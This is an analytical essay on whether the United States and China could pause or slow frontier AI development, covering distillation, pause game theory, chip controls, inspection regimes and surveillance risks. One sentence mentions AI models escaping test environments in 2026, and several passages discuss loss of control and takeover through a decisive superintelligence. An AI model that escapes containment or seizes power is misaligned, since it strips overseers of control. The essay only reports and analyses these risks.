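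Chinese companies try to distil American models on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. But Anthropic also wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and its count of messages doesn't measure how much the companies' models improved. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

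China's own research could account for more of its progress than the institute assumes. Chinese companies have been especially inventive at getting more out of fewer chips. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, since American companies can adopt the same tricks and have the chips to run many more experiments.

### Why a slower leader may slow its follower

ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI to a cyclist who drafts, riding close behind another to meet less wind and keep up with much less effort. Distillation is only one way for followers to benefit from a leader's work, and some also steal secrets. American companies pay heavily for new training data and for simulated tasks on which models practise, and the suppliers often sell the same material to others months later at a far lower price. Followers also know which ideas work. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system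 for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months, although little information was public.

If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would soon have copied what remained. They would then have to find the next improvements themselves, through the trial and error that now uses more than half of American companies' compute. Some Chinese executives see their position similarly. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to Chinese media, he said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and that it would be hard to overtake anyone that way. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

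American companies are now trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are harvesting 90 to 99 per cent less data, though it expects them to find workarounds. A model that writes software has to show its code and the actions it takes, which distillers can still collect, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies.

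Better defences would have a mixed effect on the case for slowing down. They would lengthen the American lead, perhaps towards the 13 months that compute alone would give. But if China learned to manage without American models, it would no longer slow down when American companies did, so each month of pause would shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

### Limiting compute or delaying releases

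ChinaTalk applies this reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government limits the inputs to AI development, for instance by capping companies' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. This slows the growth of capabilities, and the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it.

The Institute for Progress's figures suggest how much of their lead American laboratories might lose by giving up compute. If they gave up half, they would still have eight times as much as Chinese laboratories. Each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, so their lead would eventually shrink by about three months. Giving up three-quarters would shrink it by about six and a half months, which is nearly all of the lead if distillation kept its full effect. These estimates assume that the past relation between compute and capability still holds,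 which may not be true once AI does most of the research.

In the second kind of slowdown, companies keep building at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose that drafting, or learning from American models, saves Chinese companies six months, and that American companies hold their models for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the true gap may stay the same or even widen. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as pacing, because American companies would reach dangerous capabilities just as soon, but in unreleased models.

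A release delay would therefore protect the public from misuse of a new model and preserve the US lead over China, but it would do little about the loss of control that Amodei fears. It would also make the unreleased models more valuable to thieves. Customers can compare only the models on sale, so they would think China was catching up, and that could create political pressure to end the policy even if the true lead were safe.

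### A model of the lead

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns drafting into equations. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines a leader and a follower moving along a scale of capability. It runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the simplest version, the follower's progress each month is

*a* + δ*G*

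where *a* is progress from its own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It is fast while the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes.

If the leader halts when the gap is *G*₀, the follower catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / δ months, where *u* = δ*G*₀ / *a*.

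The number *u* compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace until then was *G*₀ / (*a* + δ*G*₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

Without diffusion, the ratio is 1, and a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress and the ratio is 2, so the same follower takes 12 months to catch up.

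The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are both assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had proposed them as a matter of judgement. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, where research accelerates, the answer is 81 per cent, but nobody has measured the real share. If it were 61 per cent, a follower six months behind would catch up in 9.1 months, and at 41 per cent it would take 7.6 months.

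A leader that slows down without halting never loses its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In Gan's model, the follower does so little research of its own that the leader could stay ahead with under 1 per cent of its compute devoted to capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But the leader would then have almost no time to react to a surprise.

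The timing of a slowdown also matters. The model assumes, pessimistically, that one country developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If both countries race, the chance is 80 per cent. A monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country raises it to 97 per cent, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the follower can draw level at the most dangerous stage. A restriction that spreads the delay over the whole period and puts more compute into safety research lowers it to 41 per cent. These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can't, the chance under the second restriction is 86 per cent.

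#### Why an agreement runs out

A pause by both countries would avoid giving up the lead, but each could still gain by cheating. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The temptation to cheat is

ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383.

Suppose a country has *w* months to respond to a secret advance, and monitoring would expose a cheat at a rate of *m* per month. Monitoring deters cheating only if *m* is at least 0.383 / *w*. But each unit of *m* takes 27 points from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating, so *m* can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

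The leader begins the pause with 12 months to respond. But Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret | Monitoring needed to deter it | Worth the cost? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | Yes |
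| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | No |

The response time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, although the visible gap between the two countries has not changed. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, far longer than 18.9 months.

The exact date means little, because it depends on invented values. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation could never begin. If a country needed two months to restart its programme, the date would come forward to month 10.9. Gan concedes that the model's values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The monitoring that deters cheating would also catch a cheat in time in only about 32 per cent of cases, and a government that feared for its survival would surely want better odds.

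Another assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the level at which the leader paused. In Gan's own calibration, a leader that observes a three-year pause while the follower cheats from the first day still reaches the top of the scale first, because the leader restarts with far more compute.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the date. As chips accumulate, each side has less time to respond, much as the United States was slow to answer the Soviet tests of 1961 because its own test sites had run down. Growth in compute drives this change, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would largely prevent it. Gan finds that if both countries committed to the same amount of safety research and could verify it, the pause would become more valuable, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

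### When would a government want to pause?

Gan takes it for granted that both countries prefer a joint pause to a race. Roussel and colleagues ask when they would. In their model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and four variables decide the outcome:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
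- *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which ruins both sides, while a state that pauses has no chance of losing control.

Take two equal rivals in a contest where the winner gets everything, so Δ is 0 and *W* is 1, and let σ be 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses gains speed by skipping precautions. In the model this boost is 0.15 / σ, or 1.5, and it raises the chance of winning to 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.5), or 81.8 per cent. Racing is then worth

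0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

The two choices are equally good when *C* is about 1.59. If a government thinks losing control would be more than 1.59 times as bad as winning would be good, it will pause as long as its rival does. If its rival is racing, the threshold rises to 8.86. These thresholds produce three of the model's four outcomes, and the fourth occurs only when there is a clear leader.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
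|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, *C* below 1.59 |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | Equal rivals, *C* between 1.59 and 8.86 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals, *C* above 8.86 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Δ of 0.2, *C* between 1.35 and 3.56 |

A threshold of 1.59 is low. Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction would set *C* far higher, so under the model they should want at least a joint pause. Governments that race must think the danger is less likely or less serious than the model assumes, or doubt that the other side would stop.

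Several assumptions may make pausing look better than it is. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent after reading surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. They use the same number to set how much speed a state gains by racing, although a dangerous shortcut is not necessarily a fast one. They also assume that a state that pauses can still win and has no risk of losing control, which implies that the pause gives it enough time to solve the safety problem. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a pause in 2023 and 2025.

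Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more likely because people take the danger more seriously. Most of their evidence comes from American polls and from American and British policy, so it is weak evidence of *C* as Chinese leaders see it. The party journal's November essay on losing control is better evidence of their view.

### Slowing the rival instead

Export controls let the United States slow China without slowing itself. Since 2019, the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales to China of the most advanced chip-making machines, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) judged that the controls had substantially slowed China despite poor enforcement. It added that the controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, so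 one impressive Chinese model does not prove that they have failed.

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The gap in what laboratories can use is much smaller, because Chinese companies buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Enforcement can help limit this access. Malaysia began requiring export permits after the American government threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the American government announced further restrictions on chips in November 2026.

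Sacks thought export controls could go too far. If Chinese companies could not buy American chips, Huawei might take the market and set the world's standards, and in 2025 Sacks believed China was only one and a half to two years behind in chip design (Jacobs, in *US tech czar warns China is only two years behind*). This position is coherent as trade policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every month counts. 80,000 Hours observes that some of the people who warn most loudly about a close race have also wanted to sell China more chips.

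Chip controls affect both how soon China might take the lead and what it could do with one. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* found in 2025 that chip shortages had hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to serve users. A country that matched the best American model but could run far fewer copies would get much less research, hacking or military planning out of it. This weakens the last step of the objection, that China would dominate if it caught up, although a single use of a very powerful model might not need many chips.

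In Gan's model, using curbs on copying to cut the rate of diffusion by 10 per cent adds about 0.6 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Using curbs on chips to slow the follower's own research by 10 per cent adds about the same. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. The model leaves out the cost and feasibility of both measures. In 2026 Anthropic argued that acting on both copying and chips could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

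#### Asking for restraint while widening the lead

In both models, a longer lead gives the United States more room to slow down alone but can make China less willing to join. In Roussel and colleagues' example, when the lead, Δ, rises from 0 to 0.2, the harm from losing control must reach 3.56 instead of 1.59 before the follower would join a pause, because a follower with little chance of winning a safe contest has less to lose by gambling. In Gan's model, if the leader expects 55 per cent of control after an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

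The political difficulty is that Washington is asking China to stop while China is behind, and is also working to keep it behind. Chinese state media have remarked on this. Japan accepted fewer battleships in 1922 partly because the United States gave up fortifying its Pacific bases in return. Washington's obvious offer now is looser chip controls. But more chips in China would give the United States less time to respond if China broke the agreement, which is presumably why Amodei wants to keep the controls at least until there is a deal both sides can verify.

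### How far ahead is far enough?

People who want a longer lead before slowing down rarely say how long it should be. On a trip to Washington, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, heard several people say that stricter chip controls and less distillation would make them more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked how long a lead they wanted, but nobody had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a longer lead was always better.

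Qian thinks the difficulty is more psychological than technical. Americans worry about Chinese advantages that have little to do with the most capable models, and good test results don't calm them. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the chips it lacks. It has many talented researchers, yet 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. China's surveillance data is also supposed to help, but recent progress depends more on specialised training material, much of which Chinese laboratories buy from abroad. When one of these worries fades, another can take its place. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

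The best reply is that even someone who isn't anxious can reasonably want a lead larger than the seven-month average. Estimates of the lead differ by several months, the lead itself has ranged from four to 14 months, and outsiders don't know what China's laboratories have built but not released. If AI research is about to accelerate sharply, a government that misjudges its lead may have no time to recover.

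This reply justifies having a margin, but the margin still has to be defined. The lead has to cover the ground the United States would lose by slowing down, plus the time it would need to notice a Chinese surge and respond. On nearly every current estimate, the lead is too small for a year-long halt by American companies alone, unless drafting matters as much as Gan assumes. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require would use up less of the lead. Lifland estimates a delay of about two months, which would leave about five months of a seven-month lead even if China did not slow down at all.

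## Does enforcing a pause require authoritarian powers?

The United States could use part of its lead for a short delay, but a pause of several years would need China to join, and then every other country that could afford enough chips. Some opponents think this is the best reason to reject a long pause. Their argument has three steps:

1. A lasting pause must bind everyone, because anyone left out could build the technology and grow rich or powerful from it.
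2. Binding everyone requires close surveillance and a power that can overrule states.
3. Whoever held that power could become a tyrant, with nobody outside to resist.

The argument that enforcing a pause requires authoritarian powers hardly applies to a halt of a few months by a handful of companies. For a longer halt, a lot depends on how much surveillance enforcement would need. Supporters of a pause have now published enough detail to check this.

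### Three versions of the argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No government could keep such a discovery secret or confiscate all the glass, so the police would have to stop each attack while somebody was preparing it. To make that possible, everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag", a set of cameras and microphones around the neck. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

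Bostrom proposes the tag to address threats from individuals. For threats from states, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, he thinks better domestic surveillance might even make things worse. His remedy for these threats is an international authority that can enforce a ban and send inspectors. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He does not say whether protection from dangerous technology would be worth these risks. His paper's implications for AI depend on whether only a few states and companies could build a dangerous system, or almost anyone could.

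A 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts that almost anyone will eventually be able to train a human-level AI system. It estimates that training one might take about 10²⁴ calculations, which then cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Better training methods would cut the cost further. Small groups can invent such methods and publish them online, so governments would have to police research too. Countries would also be tempted to host AI development despite a ban, since it could be far more profitable than being a tax haven, and governments have failed to get rid of tax havens.

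The essay concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join. Its author would accept this if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but thought the evidence was too weak, partly because GPT-4 behaved so well. The escapes from test environments in 2026 make that behavior less reassuring, but the argument about falling costs doesn't depend on it.

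The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gives the argument a religious form. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four private lectures in which he warned against a one-world state. In recordings quoted by Fortune (2026), Thiel called the modern Antichrist a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as an example and mentioned Yudkowsky alongside her. He fears that people frightened of catastrophe will accept a global government that will suppress dissent and invention. *EA as Antichrist*, a forum post that sets out his reasoning, adds that people fight over a fixed stock of resources when there is no growth, and that stopping AI would also lead to conflict because AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future.

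Thiel's version is about how rulers gain power, and governments have used emergencies to take powers that they later kept. But the campaigners he names hold no office, and the US and Chinese governments, which have the most power over AI, are declining to slow it down. Palantir also sells governments software that combines and searches personal data, and they can use it with or without a pause.

### What the inspectors would watch

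#### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario, *AI 2040*, and calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate AI, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI development would continue quickly in the early 2030s and then pause at the level of human geniuses while researchers worked on alignment. The two countries would track 98.5 per cent of AI chips through audited "whitesites". They would need one or two years to develop equipment for checking on each other without relying on trust.

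Inspectors would mostly monitor people who work in AI and would have little reason to watch anyone else. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports making research open so that people can identify dangerous work and stop doing it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes how inspectors could search a company's files for possible violations using AI agents, visit its data centres and question its staff, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already do a voluntary version of this. Engineers would lose much of their privacy at work.

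Hidden projects are the plan's main weakness. If the world had ten million AI chips, the untracked 1.5 per cent would come to 150,000, enough for a large training run if one government controlled them all. *Additional research for Plan A*, written by the plan's developers, says they remain very uncertain about covert projects and lists the domestic governance of AI in the United States as a subject for further work. The gap in domestic governance research is serious because the plan would leave two governments, one of them authoritarian, in charge of the most capable AI in the world.

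A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, predicts that enforcement will be weak at first and that the deal will become more stable once lie detection works well on people. Reliable lie detection would help inspectors question ministers about secret laboratories, but it would be at least as useful to a secret police force.

#### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities proposed a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run finished models (inference). Such chips could leave out certain operations that only training requires. Two of the researchers told Nautilus, for its article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that the pause might last ten years. Owners would gradually retire their old chips, and the public could keep using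 existing AI.

Inspectors would concentrate on chip factories and their suppliers. In an article for Mint, three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain why this might work. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. They concede that a small model trained on a single computer might go undetected, but their plan doesn't depend on detecting one. It does require a thorough census of existing chips. Scientists could still use training chips openly in special facilities under international supervision.

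This proposal involves very little surveillance of individuals, but it could still give a government a great deal of control. Manufacturers could make the new chips run only models that a regulator had approved. A careful regulator would test models for dangerous abilities, but an authoritarian one could also reject any that discussed forbidden subjects, and users could not get around a restriction built into the chip. China already reviews public chatbots for political content. The three researchers raise a different danger, that the companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

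#### Halting research as well

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give a much longer list of measures in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Most of their measures apply to chips, factories and data centres, but some apply to people. Governments might limit sales of home computers and gaming chips, or monitor some of them. They might track where important researchers are and who employs them, ban some lines of research, and monitor researchers' computers to enforce the bans.

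Few plans would need all of this. If governments stopped the production of new AI chips early enough, rivals could easily check that the factories were idle. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any limits on research. In another scenario, leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm, so they have to ban research and restrict the release of models. If powerful models have already spread, they may also have to monitor home computers.

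Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. Chips that securely report their own location get the lowest rating, but governments could start tracking researchers now, and those in a hurry might do that first.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying more on checks of the customers of chip makers and data centres. Sellers would verify the identity of anyone buying large amounts of compute, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. These checks would affect businesses more than private individuals.

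### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Most of these proposals borrow from nuclear inspection. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, all but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. These states must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. International inspectors then measure it, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. This work takes a few hundred people and doesn't involve monitoring physicists' private lives.

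Chemical inspections extend further into ordinary business. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites. A member can demand a search at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, although no member is known to have done so. The country under inspection may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. Syria had not declared all its weapons, so the system was imperfect, but it worked much better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors when the Soviet Union was running Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme.

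Neither system needed a world government or turned its members into police states, but both needed powerful countries to put pressure on others. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, judges that political pressure has done more than law to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Countries have sometimes used force as well. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. This history supports the Effective Altruism Forum essay's warning of wars better than its prediction of a world government.

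Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when there is a single point of control. Training frontier AI requires such facilities, but many people want the results. Governments would find frontier AI more tempting than nerve gas, so they would probably need stricter checks to trust one another to give it up.

#### Why arms control is rare

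Inspections can also endanger the country that admits them. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, when both would save money by doing so. They argue that a country that reveals enough to prove it is complying may also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement even if both want one.

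Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War. These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq's fear of inspections had some basis, since American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. The powers that refused to freeze their rifle designs in 1899 had cited a similar fear.

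AI raises the same problem, because inspecting a data centre could expose military work, intelligence files and company secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) discusses this trade-off, along with the difficulty of proving that something, such as a secret training project, doesn't exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a less revealing check, in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This need not reveal what the chips are computing, but an army may not want a rival to know even how many chips it has.

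Coe and Vaynman's finding is evidence against a pause leading to global tyranny. Governments that guard their secrets this closely would probably expel inspectors long before the inspectors gained control over them. A pause agreement is more likely to fail because it is too weak to catch cheating. The threat to freedom is greatest within each country, because citizens can't withdraw from their country's laws the way a government can withdraw from an agreement. Each government would have to control its own researchers and companies to satisfy the others. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which one person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Other countries would then have grounds to complain about any state that refused to monitor its citizens, even if its constitution protected their privacy.

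### Could governments wait too long?

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Barnett envisions governments banning training runs above a compute threshold and gathering large groups of chips into monitored data centres. This would fail if too many chips ended up in unknown places, if developers learned to train powerful models across many small sites, or if better methods greatly reduced the compute needed for training.

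Estimates of how fast training methods improve vary enormously. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability may fall to a third each year, or to a sixtieth. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, the same kind of chips could train it later in the following numbers:

| Years from now | Falling to a third each year | Falling to a sixtieth each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
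| 1 | 33,333 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 11,111 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,704 | Less than 1 |
| 5 | 412 | Less than 1 |
| 10 | 2 | Less than 1 |

At the slower rate, inspectors would have about ten years before they had to search for individual chips. The summary of Plan A also assumes about ten years before computing power becomes too hard to track, and the hardwired pause would last about as long. At the faster rate, inspectors would have less than three years. A pause would slow these improvements, because researchers need chips for their experiments, but Barnett doubts it could last more than a few months without some restrictions on research. Governments might interview researchers regularly about their work, but that would achieve little once AI could do the research itself.

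Enforcing a pause would become much harder if somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the restrictions began. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so inspectors would have to look for small groups of chips almost everywhere. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Politics may also become less favourable to a pause as more people depend on AI and its makers have more money for lobbying. In Gan's model, a joint pause becomes harder to maintain as chips accumulate, which is another reason to hurry.

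Barnett wants governments to begin with measures that cost little now. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip-making concentrated in a few countries and make companies disclose what their models can do. The United States and China could start exchanging information about their data centres. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals that deeply distrust each other can accept intrusive inspections when they see a strong enough reason.

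These early measures carry risks too, since later governments would inherit them. Barnett would rather have small customers rent computing power from large data centres than buy chips, which would help the few companies that already dominate that business. Barnett also admits that nobody can say where the point of no return is, so people could call for early action in any year. But a register of chips is much less intrusive than a register of researchers, and if Barnett is right, registering chips early could keep a later government from needing to register researchers. The fear of a police state is a better argument against a pause that begins late or has no planned end than against one that begins while training still takes enormous data centres.

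### How racing could concentrate power

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence, even one meant to defend liberal democracy, could end democracy in the country that wins. Many people who want the United States to race believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask who would control the system. It might be one company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment. A group with the power to defeat China's armed forces would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, so it could carry out a coup far more easily. Congress and the courts would have to rely on the group's goodwill.

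Racing increases this danger because it calls for speed and secrecy. Legislators can't supervise a project they know little about, and its managers have no time for public debate about whose orders the system should follow. Katzke and Futerman think the system should refuse illegal orders, as a soldier should, and that designing such a system takes legal and political work as well as engineering. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government project like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI with general human abilities.

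A secret project would also have to watch its own staff. During the original Manhattan Project, censors at Los Alamos opened the scientists' mail, but Soviet spies still obtained important information. Katzke and Futerman expect that intense surveillance would deter some talented people from joining an AI project. Researchers could therefore be closely watched in a race as well as under a strict pause. A pause could have public rules and international inspectors, though, while a race would give the government reasons to avoid both.

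#### Would a pause need tough policing?

Katzke and Futerman also think a pause would be easier to enforce than Gan's model implies. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that trusts its rival therefore has no reason to cheat. In Gan's model, a successful cheat does better than an honest partner, so inspectors have to be good enough to deter cheating. If Katzke and Futerman are right, inspectors mostly have to reassure each side that the other is holding back, which might take fewer inspectors and less intrusion.

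Another of their examples shows how much reassurance a government might want. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States will go ahead, because holding back looks twice as dangerous. Inspections would change that decision if they reduced the chance of China building it to below 10 per cent, even if they could not rule out a Chinese project altogether.

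The argument is weaker if no country can gain a decisive advantage. AI may improve gradually and spread through many economies, in which case several countries and companies would have similar systems and could restrain one another. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) say it isn't clear that such an advantage is possible. Katzke and Futerman also claim that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, when the same companies use the same chips to train frontier models and to serve ordinary customers. A country that developed superintelligence slowly would still have to decide who controlled it, but a pause would give it more time to do so in public.

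Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that the gains from breaking such a promise could be much larger than any penalty agreed in advance, and that its leaders may be replaced or change their goals. Americans would have the same reasons to doubt a promise from whoever won the AI race, and they would also have reason to doubt an agency that promised to give up its powers when a pause ended.

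#### Concentration without a race

Slowing down can also concentrate power. In the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), the technology analyst Gil Luria raised the danger of regulatory capture, which exists in any system of licences or approved models. Continuing at full speed doesn't remove the risk of concentrated power, since very few companies can afford to train frontier models.

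*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting AI training, tracking chips and banning dangerous research. It concedes that these measures would create some risk of authoritarianism but considers that risk smaller than on the present course. The comparison is a matter of judgement, because nobody has tried either a global pause or a race all the way to superintelligence.

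The American government can already stop an AI model without a pause in force, as it did with an export order to Anthropic in June 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the order came in a private letter, apparently after Amazon's chief executive called the administration. A pause law would let officials stop more models than they can now, but if it had published thresholds, an end date and a right of appeal, it would also give them less freedom to choose which company to stop.
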